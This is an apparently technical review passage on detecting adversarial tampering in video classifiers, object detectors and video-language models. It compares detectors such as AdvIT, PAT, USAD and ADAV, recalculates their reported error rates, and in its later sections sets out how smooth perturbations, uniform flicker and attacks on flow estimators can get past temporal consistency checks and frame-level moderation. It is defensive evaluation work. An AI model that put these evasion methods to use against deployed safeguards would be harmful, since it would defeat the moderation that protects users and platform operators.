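The detector by Jia and colleagues needs no optical flow. It runs the classifier on each frame separately, with the connections that normally carry information between frames removed, and compares the labels. A frame whose label differs from those of both its neighbours is an exception. The exception index is the share of such frames in a clip of T frames:

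α = (1/T) × (number of frames n with f(n) ≠ f(n−1) and f(n) ≠ f(n+1))

where f(n) is the label of frame n. Below 0.175, the detector treats the video as clean. From 0.175 up to 0.30 it reports a sparse attack, and at 0.30 or above a dense one. The distinction matters because each verdict triggers a different repair.

For a clip of 40 frames, the thresholds correspond to 7 and 12 exceptions. Suppose the clip shows someone playing the cello, and an attacker has altered 9 frames so that the classifier labels each one "hammering". If at least two clean frames separate each altered frame from the next, there are 9 exceptions and the index is 0.225, so the detector correctly reports a sparse attack. If the altered frames alternate with clean ones, the 8 clean frames between them also differ from both their neighbours. That makes 17 exceptions and an index of 0.425, so the detector reports a dense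 attack. If the 9 altered frames form one block, each has at least one neighbour with the same label, so the index is 0 and the detector classifies the video as clean.

The index can also miss an attack that alters too few frames. According to Thakur and Li, the sparse attack used in these tests succeeded 60% of the time with a single altered frame, which would give a 40-frame clip an index of 0.025.

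Jia and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.175 after testing eight thresholds on what they describe as 500 clean videos, 500 with a sparse attack and 500 with a dense one. Their results can't have come from that set. At a threshold of 0.075, they report a recall of 95%, which is 950 of the 1,000 altered videos, and a precision of 58%. If those 950 correct flags are 58% of all flags, another 688 clean videos must have been flagged, but the set had only 500. Even a detector that flagged every video would have a precision of 67%. The next table repeats the calculation for all eight thresholds.

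| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False alarms needed among 500 clean videos | False alarm rate if the classes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 58% | 95% | 688 | 69% |
| 0.10 | 60% | 95% | 633 | 63% |
| 0.125 | 60% | 90% | 600 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 63% | 89% | 523 | 52% |
| 0.175 | 68% | 88% | 414 | 41% |
| 0.20 | 66% | 75% | 386 | 39% |
| 0.225 | 70% | 71% | 304 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 62% | 266 | 27% |

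Four of the eight rows are impossible if the test set was as described. All eight would make sense if it held equal numbers of clean and altered videos, in which case the chosen threshold flags about 41% of clean videos. If the set was as described, the threshold flags 83% of them. Either rate is far too high for a detector that rejects uploads.

The second threshold has a similar problem. At 0.30, the detector labels 75% of dense attacks as dense, with a precision of 58%. Given the stated set of 500 videos of each kind, it must also label about 54% of sparse attacks as dense, so its choice of repair is only slightly better than a guess. Jia and colleagues plot the index for a few hundred videos and conclude that simple thresholds separate the groups. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

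### Subtracting the neighbours

PAT, the method by Thakur and Li, skips the classifier's output and works on the pixels. For each frame it computes a transition frame, the average of the two neighbours minus the frame itself:

Xₜᵗʳ = (Xₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₊₁)/2 − Xₜ

If a pixel on a wall has a brightness of 120 in all three frames, the result is 0. If an attack raises the middle value to 123, the result is −3. A viewer wouldn't see that change on the wall, but the −3 stands out among the surrounding zeros. Moving objects also produce nonzero results, so a small neural network has to learn to distinguish motion from tampering.

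Thakur and Li train this network on simulated tampering and use real perturbations only to test it. They add random noise to the transition frames of clean videos, drawing a new noise strength for each frame, and train the network to tell noisy frames from clean ones.

On UCF-101, a collection of human-action videos, PAT reached an AUC of 97.6% on the sparse attack and 94.1% on the dense one. The reported AUC for AdvIT on the sparse attack was 97%. A version of PAT trained on real attacks reached 99.8% on dense attacks but only 93.4% on sparse ones. With a threshold of three flagged frames per video, PAT detected 92.9% of sparse attacks and 88.3% of dense ones. It took 0.01 seconds per video on an Nvidia Titan XP, a graphics card from 2017.

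The detector needed both transition frames and noise of varying strength. With original frames instead of transition frames, it classified about 52% of frames correctly, close to guessing. With noise of one fixed strength, the best result on dense attacks was 65%, compared with 83% when the strength varied.

Two published numbers need care. Thakur and Li claim an improvement of 17 percentage points over the 77% AUC they attribute to Jia and colleagues. Jia and colleagues report no AUC, but they do report an F1 score of 77%, which combines precision and recall and isn't comparable with an AUC. The other number is PAT's frame detection rate of 75.9% on the hand-gesture videos. The formula also counts clean frames, and the attacker altered only 4 of 16 frames, so a detector that never flagged anything would score 75% on the attacked clips. The table's caption suggests that the rate may cover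 only altered frames, in which case 75.9% is a real but modest result.

### Testing a batch instead of a frame

All three of these detectors use a threshold tuned on examples. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a test that limits the false alarm rate by construction. The test compares a batch of inputs with a reference set known to be clean and checks whether both could come from the same source.

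The comparison uses two statistics computed from the target classifier's internal features. One measures how widely the features of a batch are spread, because altered inputs tend to be either more scattered or less scattered than clean ones. The other measures how much each input's features change when the tester adds faint random noise, because altered inputs often lie close to the boundary between two labels and their features change more. USAD combines the two statistics into a single score, giving less weight to the information they share.

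To set the threshold, the method pools the batch and the reference set, shuffles them, splits them again at random and recomputes the score. After 100 shuffles, it flags the batch if the original score is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones. When the batch is clean, the original split is one more random split, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The main results are for still images, though the team also tested the method on UCF-101 videos. With perturbations of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, USAD detected every batch of 10 altered images, while an older test of the same type detected 29% of them. Against an adaptive attack designed to keep the score low, USAD detected 82% of batches of 10 images and 99.8% of batches of 20. Checking a batch of 50 took 0.13 seconds for small images and 0.77 seconds for larger ones.

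The test weakens when clean inputs dilute the batch. When 60% of the images in a 50-image batch were clean, USAD flagged 90% of batches. At 80% clean, it flagged only 35%, although the spread statistic alone still flagged 78%. The sparse attack on 9 of 40 frames leaves 77.5% of the frames clean, which is close to the 80% case. USAD is therefore better suited to dense attacks, unless video frames behave very differently from separate images.

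Applying the test to frames from a single video raises another problem. The 5% limit depends on the batch and the reference set being random draws from the same source when there is no attack. Forty frames of one cello performance resemble each other far more than they resemble frames from many different videos, so the test could flag them even if none had been altered. Zhou and colleagues warn that harmless shifts can also trigger it. It would be safer to take one frame from each of many uploads and test whether the stream as a whole has changed. This could reveal a campaign of altered uploads, but it wouldn't show which video to remove.

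Even with a guaranteed false alarm rate of 5%, a detector would raise about 108 false alarms per hour of video, because an hour at 30 frames a second contains 2,160 batches of 50 frames.

### False alarms per hour

A defence for self-driving cars shows how quickly false alarms accumulate in continuous video. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) addresses visible patches, such as a printed pattern on a road sign, that make an object detector miss most or all objects in view. Its method, ADAV, compares the detector's raw output for the current frame, a list of 25,200 candidate boxes, with the output for the frame half a second earlier. It measures disagreement as the mean squared difference between the two lists.

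When both frames were clean, this difference averaged 25.5, with a standard deviation of 6.2. When one contained a patch, the difference averaged 46.9, with a standard deviation of 4.7. A threshold of 36 lies 1.69 standard deviations above the clean average and 2.32 below the patched one. If both distributions were normal, that threshold would flag about 4.5% of clean frames and miss about 1% of patched ones.

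A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a 4.5% false alarm rate means nearly 4,900 false alarms an hour. Many would come in runs, because neighbouring frames resemble each other, and a system could merge each run into one event. Even so, the car would be on alert for almost three minutes of every hour. Checking only every half second would reduce the count to about 325. Raising the threshold to 44 would reduce it to about 150 at the full frame rate, but the check would then miss 27% of patched frames.

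The measured results are worse than this approximation predicts. For large patches, Mu reports a recall of 95% and a precision of 83%. Assuming equal numbers of clean and patched frames, which is consistent with the reported accuracy of 88%, these figures imply a false alarm rate of about 19%, or 21,000 frames an hour. Under the normal approximation, a threshold that caught 95% of patched frames would flag only 1.4% of clean ones. The real distribution of clean differences probably has a long upper tail, from moments such as sharp turns and sudden changes of light. Recall was only 52% for small patches, though these also do less damage.

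Mu argues that false alarms matter little here because an alarm only starts a second stage. That stage traces the disagreement back to individual pixels, adds up their contributions within squares of 20 × 20 pixels and paints over any squares whose totals stand out. If none do, the frame is left unchanged. The object detector's accuracy on clean video, on a scale of 0 to 1, fell only from 0.46 to 0.44, which supports the argument. On patched video it rose from 0.22 to 0.36, a little over half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The second stage is slow, though. On patched video the system processed 20 frames a second, while the cameras recorded 30.

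All the patches in this test were added digitally to dashcam recordings, and each appeared between 1 and 10 seconds into the video. ADAV assumes that the first half second is clean. A patch in view from the start affects both outputs in the same way, so they agree and ADAV raises no alarm. The test did not include this case, even though a car may well start up while parked in front of a sign.

The same limit applies to PAT, because anything that looks identical in three consecutive frames cancels out in the subtraction. This usefully removes dirt on a lens or a channel logo, but it also removes a motionless sticker in front of a security camera. AdvIT is less affected by whether the pattern stays still, but if a patch moves with the object it is stuck to, the optical flow carries it into the pseudo-frame intact. Comparing neighbouring frames can detect such a patch when it first appears,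 but a patch that was present from the start requires a different kind of check.

### Cuts, flashes and fast motion

Edited video contains many harmless breaks between neighbouring frames, and the detectors react to them differently.

The frames before and after a cut show different scenes, and no optical flow can turn one into the other. AdvIT with k = 5 uses at least one frame from the wrong scene for each of the five frames after the cut. ADAV, which looks back half a second, would be wrong for 15 frames at 30 frames a second. In PAT, a cut leaves large traces in the two frames beside it. This is below the limit of three flagged frames, but two cuts in one 40-frame clip could exceed it. Jia and colleagues' index handles cuts best because if the label changes from "cello" to "hammering" and stays there, every frame still has the same label as at least one neighbour.

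A one-frame camera flash, by contrast, can produce an exception in the index, but one exception is only 2.5% of a 40-frame clip. The flash also disturbs AdvIT twice, first as the frame under test and then as the source for later pseudo-frames.

Fast motion makes flow estimates less reliable and exposes background that no earlier frame shows. Xiao et al.'s tests with noisy flow suggest that moderate errors do little harm, but those tests measured segmentation under strong attacks. A classifier that distinguishes similar gestures may be more sensitive to flow errors.

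Detectors usually handle cuts by finding them first and comparing frames only within a shot. The first frame of a shot has no earlier neighbour, so the detector has to predict it from later frames. A shot of one or two frames leaves almost nothing to compare, so the system should send it to another check instead of accepting it. Operators should measure the false alarm rate separately for edited footage, sports, concerts and fixed cameras, because a threshold that suits a fixed camera in a car park may wrongly flag many music videos.

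### Using the check with newer models

AdvIT, PAT and the exception index date from around 2020, and the video classifiers they protected are now old. Their tests used classifiers, object detectors and similar models, whose outputs are easy to compare. Neither these tests nor Mu's included a video-language model, so the results don't show how well the methods would protect one.

Two text answers can differ in wording but agree in substance, so with a video-language model it makes more sense to compare outputs from an earlier stage. A defender could run only the vision encoder on a frame and its pseudo-frame, then measure the distance between the two sets of visual tokens. This would avoid running the language model several times, but it would need new thresholds because distance between tokens may not behave like overlap between boxes. PAT would be easier to carry over because it never uses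 the protected model's output, but a defender would have to test whether simulated noise still resembles the perturbations that work against current encoders.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm leaves the operator with three options: reject the video, drop the suspicious frames or repair them.

Rejecting a flagged video is the simplest response, but every false alarm then blocks a harmless video. This would be unworkable at the 41% false alarm rate implied for the exception index. Holding the video for a person to review is less harsh but takes staff time.

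If the detector flags a sampled frame, such as frame 300, the system can use frame 299 or 301 instead after checking that frame too. The model loses almost no information, because the replacement shows the same scene a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. This doesn't work in a dense attack, where every possible replacement is also altered. The system should also limit the number of replacements and send a video for review if it has to replace half of the frames.

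Jia and colleagues tested repair. For sparse attacks, they rebuild an altered frame from a clean neighbour, using a technique from video compression:

1. Divide the altered frame into small patches.
2. For each patch, search the clean neighbour for the patch with the smallest average difference in brightness.
3. Record how far the patch has moved and what difference remains.
4. Compress that remaining difference, which removes fine detail, including much of the perturbation.
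5. Assemble the new frame from the clean patches and the compressed differences.

The repair raised a classifier's accuracy on videos with a sparse attack from 31% to 64%. The same classifier scored 78% on clean videos, so the repair recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Repairing clean videos lowered accuracy only to 76%, which is helpful because the detector often raises false alarms.

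Rebuilding frames with patches from a neighbour had no effect on dense attacks, and accuracy stayed at 59%. These attacks alter every frame, so the patches carry perturbations of their own into the rebuilt frame. For these videos, Jia and colleagues use a neural network that compresses and restores each frame separately. This raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, but lowered it on clean videos from 89% to 81%. They tested sparse and dense attacks on different classifiers, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

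They also tested the full system, which runs detection first and then whichever repair the detector selects, on 500 clean videos and 1,000 altered ones. Accuracy was 26% with no defence, 48% with the full system, and 44% when every video received the frame-by-frame repair without detection. The full system's 4-point advantage over repairing every video amounts to 60 of the 1,500 videos. In the earlier test on the first classifier, the frame-by-frame repair lowered accuracy on clean videos by 12 points, which also comes to 60 videos out of 500. So the detector's entire benefit may have come from sparing clean videos a harmful repair, rather than from helping to fix more of the altered ones.

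Lo and Patel noted that this defence had been tested only against black-box attacks. They favour adversarial training, which changes the classifier instead of the video. During training, a simulated attacker looks for the perturbation that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns to label the altered video correctly. Training on several kinds of attack at once tends to reduce accuracy on clean video. Their method, MultiBN, therefore uses separate normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values, for clean videos, faint perturbations and visible ones. A small module selects the layers for each input. The method does not have to flag altered videos, but the operator has to retrain the model, which requires access to its weights.

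Newer work on repair uses diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures. To purify an input, the defender typically adds noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. *VideoPure* (2025) claims to be the first framework to do this for video recognition. Applying the image method directly to video works less well and takes too long, because the method ignores the time dimension. VideoPure runs the classifier on several intermediate results of the purification and chooses the label by a vote over the predictions. The paper reports better overall protection than other purification methods against black-box, gray-box and adaptive attacks.

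Purification doesn't need clean neighbouring frames, so it could help with the dense attacks that defeated frame rebuilding. It is less certain to protect against attackers who know about the diffusion model. Zhou and colleagues note that a diffusion-based detector for images proved vulnerable to attacks designed for it, so adaptive tests, which use such attacks, are the most important part of any evaluation. Voting also suits a classifier better than a video-language model, because matching labels are easier to count than free-text answers.

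## Attacks that stay smooth over time

Most published detection rates for temporal consistency checks come from tests in which the attacker did not try to evade the check. An adaptive attacker must make the model err on a frame and also make its outputs on the neighbouring frames agree with that error.

Some detectors are harder for a smooth attack to evade than others. The exception index compares only labels, so an attack that gives every frame of a clip the same wrong label scores 0. AdvIT is harder to evade because the wrong output has to reappear on the pseudo-frame. PAT does not use the model's output, so the perturbation itself must leave little trace in the difference between a frame and the average of its neighbours.

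### What AdvIT's adaptive test measured

Xiao et al. ran an adaptive test of their own. An ordinary attack looks for a perturbation E that minimises a loss ℓ(g(Xₜ + E), Y), where g is the model and Y is the wrong output that the attacker wants. The adaptive version adds the same loss for the pseudo-frames:

ℓ(g(Xₜ + E), Y) + (1/30) × Σ_z Σᵢ ℓ(g(warp(R(Xₜ₋ᵢ, Xₜ + E) + α_z, Xₜ₋ᵢ)), Y)

The index i runs over the k earlier frames, and z runs over 30 random draws of the noise that AdvIT adds to the flow. Averaging over the draws favours a perturbation that works for typical noise rather than only for one lucky draw. The printed formula omits g from the second part, apparently a misprint, because Y is a model output, not a picture.

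The detection rate hardly changed, but the abstract by Xiao et al. gives no figure for it, and the supplement containing the formula has no table of results for adaptive attacks.

In this formula, the attacker can vary only E, the change to the current frame. The pseudo-frames take all their pixels from the unaltered earlier frames, so the attacker can influence them only by misleading the flow estimator R about where things have moved. The misplaced clean pixels would then have to make the model produce exactly the error the attacker wants for most of the noise draws, and it isn't surprising that this failed. The result is fair evidence that someone who controls a single frame will struggle to pass AdvIT, but anyone who uploads a video controls all of its frames.

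In Xiao et al.'s test with altered earlier frames, the attacker computed each frame's perturbation separately and took no account of the detector.

That test supports the reasoning behind AdvIT. In some of the segmentation runs, the attacker wanted the same false picture in every frame, such as stripes or the text "ICCV 2019". If the earlier frame's perturbation had still worked after the flow moved it, both outputs would have shown that picture and agreed. AdvIT still separated altered frames from clean ones perfectly, so ordinary perturbations stop working when the flow moves them. The supplement describes no test in which the attacker computes the perturbations of several frames together so that they keep working.

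### A pattern that moves with the scene

What would happen in that missing test follows partly from how warping works. For a given flow, warping only moves and blends pixels, so it treats the picture and the perturbation separately:

warp(Xₜ₋₁ + Eₜ₋₁) = warp(Xₜ₋₁) + warp(Eₜ₋₁)

The first part predicts the clean current frame. Suppose the perturbation follows the scene, so when a car moves three pixels left, the pattern on the car moves with it. Then warp(Eₜ₋₁) is close to Eₜ, and the pseudo-frame is close to Xₜ + Eₜ, the altered frame under test. The model makes the same mistake on both frames, so AdvIT detects no inconsistency, just as with a patch stuck to a moving object.

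This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it has limits. Warping blurs fine detail, and noise in the flow blurs it further. Newly visible background has no earlier pattern to carry forward. The attacker also needs one pattern that keeps working as the object turns, shrinks or passes into shadow, which is harder than finding a new pattern for every frame.

PAT would react differently, because a fine pattern that moves three pixels per frame no longer matches the average of the neighbouring frames pixel by pixel, so the subtraction leaves a trace. But that trace may look like ordinary motion, which PAT's network was trained to ignore. Running PAT beside AdvIT would still make the attacker's task harder in moving scenes. It would help less with a fixed camera and a still background, where a motionless pattern both matches the still scene and cancels in the subtraction.

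*Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that perturbations can still work when carried from one frame to another. The method is meant to protect people, who alter their own videos before posting them so that face detectors miss the faces. This makes the footage harder to use for face-swapping. The video version, VideoFacePoison, computes the perturbation for one frame and carries it to adjacent frames along the optical flow, instead of computing a new one for each frame. This saves computing time, and Zhu and colleagues report that it retains "favorable attack performance".

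The experiments cover five face detectors and eleven face-swapping models, but no consistency detector. They show that a moved pattern can still fool a model, but don't test whether the model's outputs would agree closely enough to stay below AdvIT's threshold.

### Flicker that resembles changing light

A perturbation that is uniform across the frame doesn't have to follow the scene. Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, add the same colour offset to every pixel in a frame and change the offset from frame to frame. The result looks like a slight flicker in the lighting.

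The flicker's thickness is the average size of the offset, and its roughness is the offset's average change between consecutive frames. Both are percentages of the full brightness range. The search for the offsets penalises their size, the difference between offsets in consecutive frames, and the change in that difference over time.

| Flicker computed for | Classifier | Videos misclassified | Thickness | Roughness |
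|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One video | R(2+1)D | 93% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Any video | I3D | 93% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Any video, starting at any moment | I3D | 83% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The offsets in the first row are about 2.6 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and they change by about 2.1 levels per frame. The flickers that work on any video are far stronger, around 40 levels, and visible to people. Pony and colleagues also used a coloured light bulb to produce such flickers in a real room, so the attacker doesn't always need access to the video file.

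The paper reports no test against a consistency detector. An earlier preprint, *Patternless Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Networks* (Naeh, Pony and Mannor, 2020), claims that leading image-based methods cannot detect the flicker, but those methods inspect frames one at a time. The formulas for AdvIT and PAT indicate how each would probably behave.

A uniform offset is the same at every pixel, so neither AdvIT's warp nor the noise in the flow changes it. A pseudo-frame built from only the previous frame therefore has that frame's offset instead of the current one. When AdvIT tests a whole clip, it compares the clip with a copy whose flicker is delayed by one frame. The last row of the table describes a flicker designed to work at any delay, so the copy would probably mislead the classifier too. AdvIT might still raise an alarm if the classifier gave the two clips different wrong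 labels, or if the change in brightness disturbed the flow estimate.

For PAT, let δₜ be the offset of frame t. Its contribution to the transition frame is

(δₜ₋₁ + δₜ₊₁)/2 − δₜ = ½ × (δₜ₋₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₊₁)

The bracket on the right is the change in the difference between consecutive offsets, one of the two quantities that Pony and colleagues penalise. Their penalties made the flicker less noticeable to viewers and also shrank the trace that PAT looks for. On average, that trace can't exceed the roughness, so for the first row of the table it averages at most about 2.1 brightness levels. PAT's network learned to recognise random noise, but this trace is the same for every pixel, and no one has tested whether the network would flag it.

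A flicker that is uniform across the frame is simpler to counter. The defender can calculate each frame's average colour, smooth the averages over time, and shift each frame's colour to match. This removes the fast part of the flicker, except in pixels at full black or white. Subtracting the average colour would remove the slow part too, but the classifier would need training on such frames and would lose information about real lighting changes. An attacker who knew about either defence could respond by varying the offset slightly across the frame.

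Ordinary flicker can also mislead these models. When Pony and colleagues limited the offsets to 20% of the brightness range, random flicker made I3D misclassify 32% to 48% of the videos it had previously labelled correctly, compared with 93% for the computed flicker. If a flicker detector wrongly flags concert footage as tampered with, the alarm may therefore still be a useful warning that the label is unreliable.

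### Smooth video tested against AdvIT

*StyleFool* (2022) tests AdvIT directly on altered videos designed to be consistent over time. The test used 50 altered videos from each of two human-action video collections, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, and checked five frames in each video against the three frames before them. The table gives AdvIT's AUC.

| Attack | C3D, UCF-101 | C3D, HMDB-51 | I3D, UCF-101 | I3D, HMDB-51 |
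|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier attacks | 93–99% | 92–97% | 95–98% | 93–95% |
| Temporally consistent videos | 58% | 54% | 53% | 52% |

If each test used as many clean videos as altered ones, the results would vary by around 6 percentage points by chance, so none of the four is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gap between these results and those for the other attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

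The attack used smooth changes to make the videos look natural, and its search didn't use AdvIT's output, so it wasn't strictly an adaptive attack on AdvIT. An attack aimed at the detector would presumably do at least as well. However, the changes weren't limited to a few brightness levels, so the result doesn't settle how AdvIT would perform against a smooth perturbation that is that small.

*StyleFool* also tested ComDefend, a defence that compresses and restores each frame. ComDefend recovered the correct label for 34% to 53% of the temporally consistent videos, compared with 74% to 95% of the videos from the other attacks. So an operator can't rely on running every video through a repair step to correct the ones that the detector misses.

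Attacks don't always need to be smooth over time to succeed. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) placed AdvIT in front of a C3D classifier and tested the combination with a sparse attack that uses only the system's responses. AdvIT reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 70%, and adversarial training reduced it further, to 60%. These figures are hard to compare with AUCs because they depend on AdvIT's threshold, and the paper doesn't give the false alarm rate at that threshold.

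In *ReToMe-VA*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make natural-looking changes to whole clips and scored the results for motion smoothness and flickering. Their summary reports success against "various defense methods" but doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether the attack gets past consistency checks. The next table summarizes the evidence for each kind of smooth change.

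| Source | Kind of change | Result against a consistency detector |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Pattern carried along the optical flow | No such test among the listed experiments |
| Pony and colleagues | Uniform flicker | No test reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Natural-looking changes from an image generator | None named in the summary of results |
| *StyleFool* | Natural-looking changes designed to be consistent over time | AdvIT's AUC fell to 52–58% |

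### The flow estimator as a target

An attacker can also try to mislead the neural network that estimates the optical flow for AdvIT. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich et al., 2018) showed that faint changes to video frames can pass through a flow estimator and cause a classifier that relies on the flow to fail. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (Koren, 2022) targeted the flow of a single object, such as one vehicle in a street scene. A defender who checks only whether the flow looks plausible overall could miss an error confined to one object.

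If the flow is wrong in an arbitrary way, the pseudo-frame is scrambled, the model's outputs become inconsistent, and AdvIT raises an alarm. An attacker can therefore cause false alarms by misleading the flow estimator at random. Uploading many harmless videos that set off the detector might persuade the operator to raise the threshold or switch it off. Suppressing an alarm requires a much more specific error, and the attempt to do so in Xiao et al.'s adaptive test failed.

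A natural response is to give the estimator its own defence. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested this against visible patches, using seven flow estimators and two defences. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) darkens areas where brightness changes unusually sharply, which is typical of adversarial patches. Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) fills similar areas with colours from their surroundings.

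Researchers had previously tested these defences on optical flow only with patches computed without taking the defences into account. Scheurer and colleagues also computed patches with each defence in place, adding a penalty for the sharp changes that the defences are designed to detect. The table gives results for four of the estimators on driving scenes. The first three columns of numbers show the average error of the estimated motion on clean frames, in pixels. The last three show how much a patch changes the estimate elsewhere in the frame. Where there is a defence, the patch was computed against it.

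| Estimator | Clean error, no defence | Clean error, LGS | Clean error, ILP | Change from patch, no defence | Change from patch, LGS | Change from patch, ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.70 | 16.46 | 73.74 | 23.36 | 55.26 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| GMA | 0.61 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.56 | 1.60 | 1.51 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

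For the three accurate estimators, both defences more than doubled the error on clean frames and also made the estimates less stable under attack. Only FlowNetC, the oldest of the four, became more robust. LGS reduced the change from 73.74 to 3.75 pixels when the patches were computed without knowledge of the defence, but the change was still 23.36 pixels when they took it into account. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind create a false sense of security.

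Part of the apparent loss of robustness comes from how it is measured, which is by comparing the defended estimator's output on an attacked frame with its output on the clean frame. On clean frames, the defences damage kerbs, windows and other sharp details across the picture. When a patch has even sharper contrast, the damage is concentrated there instead, so the output for the rest of the frame may be better than without the patch, and that improvement is scored as instability. A plain checkerboard changed the output of the LGS-defended RAFT by 1.45 pixels, almost as much as a carefully computed patch. The loss of accuracy on clean frames doesn't depend on this measure, and it is reason enough not to put these filters in front of AdvIT.

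Replacing AdvIT's estimator looks more promising than filtering its input. AdvIT uses FlowNet 2.0, a successor to FlowNetC. The patches hardly affected RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, even without a defence. The study tested only visible patches, so a defender would still have to check how these estimators respond to faint changes across the whole frame.

### How a defender can respond

AdvIT relies mainly on noise in the flow to protect against adaptive attackers. Xiao et al. used ordinary attacks in their segmentation runs with stronger noise, so the results show that AdvIT can tolerate the noise, but not that the noise stops a smooth attack.

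The noise helps more against fine perturbations than coarse ones. Suppose a pattern of regular stripes is shifted sideways by one pixel. If the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, the correlation between the original and shifted patterns is cos(2π × 1/4) = 0. If they repeat every 32 pixels, it is still 0.98. Reducing it to 0 for the coarser stripes would take a shift of about 8 pixels, and noise that large would also spoil the pseudo-frames of clean video and raise the false alarm rate.

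A defender could also run several flow estimators and require agreement with all of their pseudo-frames. Xiao et al. report that an attack on one estimator is hard to transfer to another, but Inkawhich and colleagues found that changes computed with FlowNet 2.0 also worked on classifiers that used two older flow methods. Both findings can hold because causing a wrong label is easier than producing a particular pseudo-frame. Inkawhich and colleagues had trained their copy of FlowNet 2.0 to imitate one of the two older methods, which would have made that transfer easier.

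Using several flow estimators helps only if the attack works by misleading the flow estimate. If the perturbation moves with the scene, any accurate estimator will carry it to the right place, and a more accurate one will preserve it better.

Comparing frames that are further apart forces the attacker to keep the pattern working for longer. For the faintest flicker in Pony and colleagues' tests, the offset changes by about 2.1 brightness levels between consecutive frames. Over a gap of five frames, the average difference could be larger, but at most twice the average offset, or about 5.1 levels, which is a modest gain for the defender. Longer gaps should help more against patterns that follow moving objects, since more of the background becomes newly visible and the light has more time to change. These changes also make the flow less accurate on clean video, so the threshold has to rise as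 the gap grows.

Making an attack smooth can require larger changes to the video, but this drawback seems bearable for the attacker. On one deliberately difficult video, Pony and colleagues computed one flicker to be as faint as possible and another to be as smooth as possible. The smooth one needed an average offset of 7.45% of the brightness range, about two and a half times the faint one's 2.97%, yet viewers would find it harder to notice. A uniform flicker can vary only 270 numbers, while a 90-frame clip at I3D's resolution contains about 13.5 million colour values. Even with this restriction, the attack changed the label of every video in the single-video test.

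*Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) found a similar trade-off with protective perturbations, which people add to their own videos to stop generative models from imitating them. Perturbations computed without regard to time gave the strongest protection at first, but three filters that smooth a video over time removed nearly all of that protection. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image similarity, rose by more than 20 decibels, so the squared error fell by a factor of more than 100. For perturbations designed to be consistent over time, the ratio rose by less than 3 decibels, so the squared error fell by a factor of less than two.

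Smoothing a video over time may remove ordinary perturbations with little computation, but attacks that get past a consistency check are likely to survive smoothing too. Because the two defenses share this weakness, combining them gives less protection than one would expect from their separate results.

A related defence was much less effective under an adaptive attack. *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) observes that perturbations distort the estimated flow. Before classifying a video, its defence searches for a counter-perturbation that makes the frames and the flow consistent again. This improved robustness by up to 72 percentage points against ordinary attacks, and by a little over 7 against an attacker who knew about the defence. The first figure is a best case, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the defence gave some protection against the informed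 attacker, which is more than AdvIT did in the *StyleFool* test.

### Video-language models

Adaptive tests of a consistency check placed in front of a video-language model are either absent from the literature or hard to find. There is little research on defending even ordinary video models. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes such research as "notably lacking".

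If a defence compares visual tokens from neighbouring frames, an attacker with access to the vision encoder can search for a perturbation that shifts the tokens of all those frames in the same direction. A company that builds its product on a freely downloadable encoder gives attackers that access.

Frame sampling affects how much of a video an attacker has to alter. Suppose a system takes 32 frames from a two-minute video and checks each against the five frames before it. An attacker who knows the positions can control everything the model and the check receive by altering 192 of the 3,600 frames. If the sampling grid has a secret random start, the attacker has to alter nearly the whole video and keep the pattern consistent through every movement in it. The pattern doesn't have to stay consistent across cuts, because the check can't compare frames across them.

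A secret start therefore makes the attack harder, but it doesn't give the check the clean neighbouring frames it needs. Anyone who builds such a check should test it against perturbations computed jointly for all the frames of a shot, at the threshold used in practice. Without that test, a pass is good evidence only that the video hasn't been carelessly tampered with.

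## Running image moderation on sampled frames

The simplest defence against harmful footage that nobody has altered is a frame-level guard, which checks each sampled frame separately. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, explain that providers of video generators keep such checks because they are cheap and carry over from image moderation without changes. The procedure is:

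1. Sample frames from the original file, on an even grid with a secret start.
2. Send each frame to the guard as a separate image. If the guard accepts text, add the user's request.
3. Record the category that the guard returns for each frame and, if it gives one, a score from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the results into one verdict for the video.
5. Pass the video, block it or hold it for review. Keep the times of the flagged frames so that a reviewer can go straight to them.

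### Four ways to combine the verdicts

The usual rule flags a video if the guard flags any of its frames. This catches the most harm, but the guard's mistakes add up. If it wrongly flags a share p of harmless frames, and its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless videos that it flags after N frames is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

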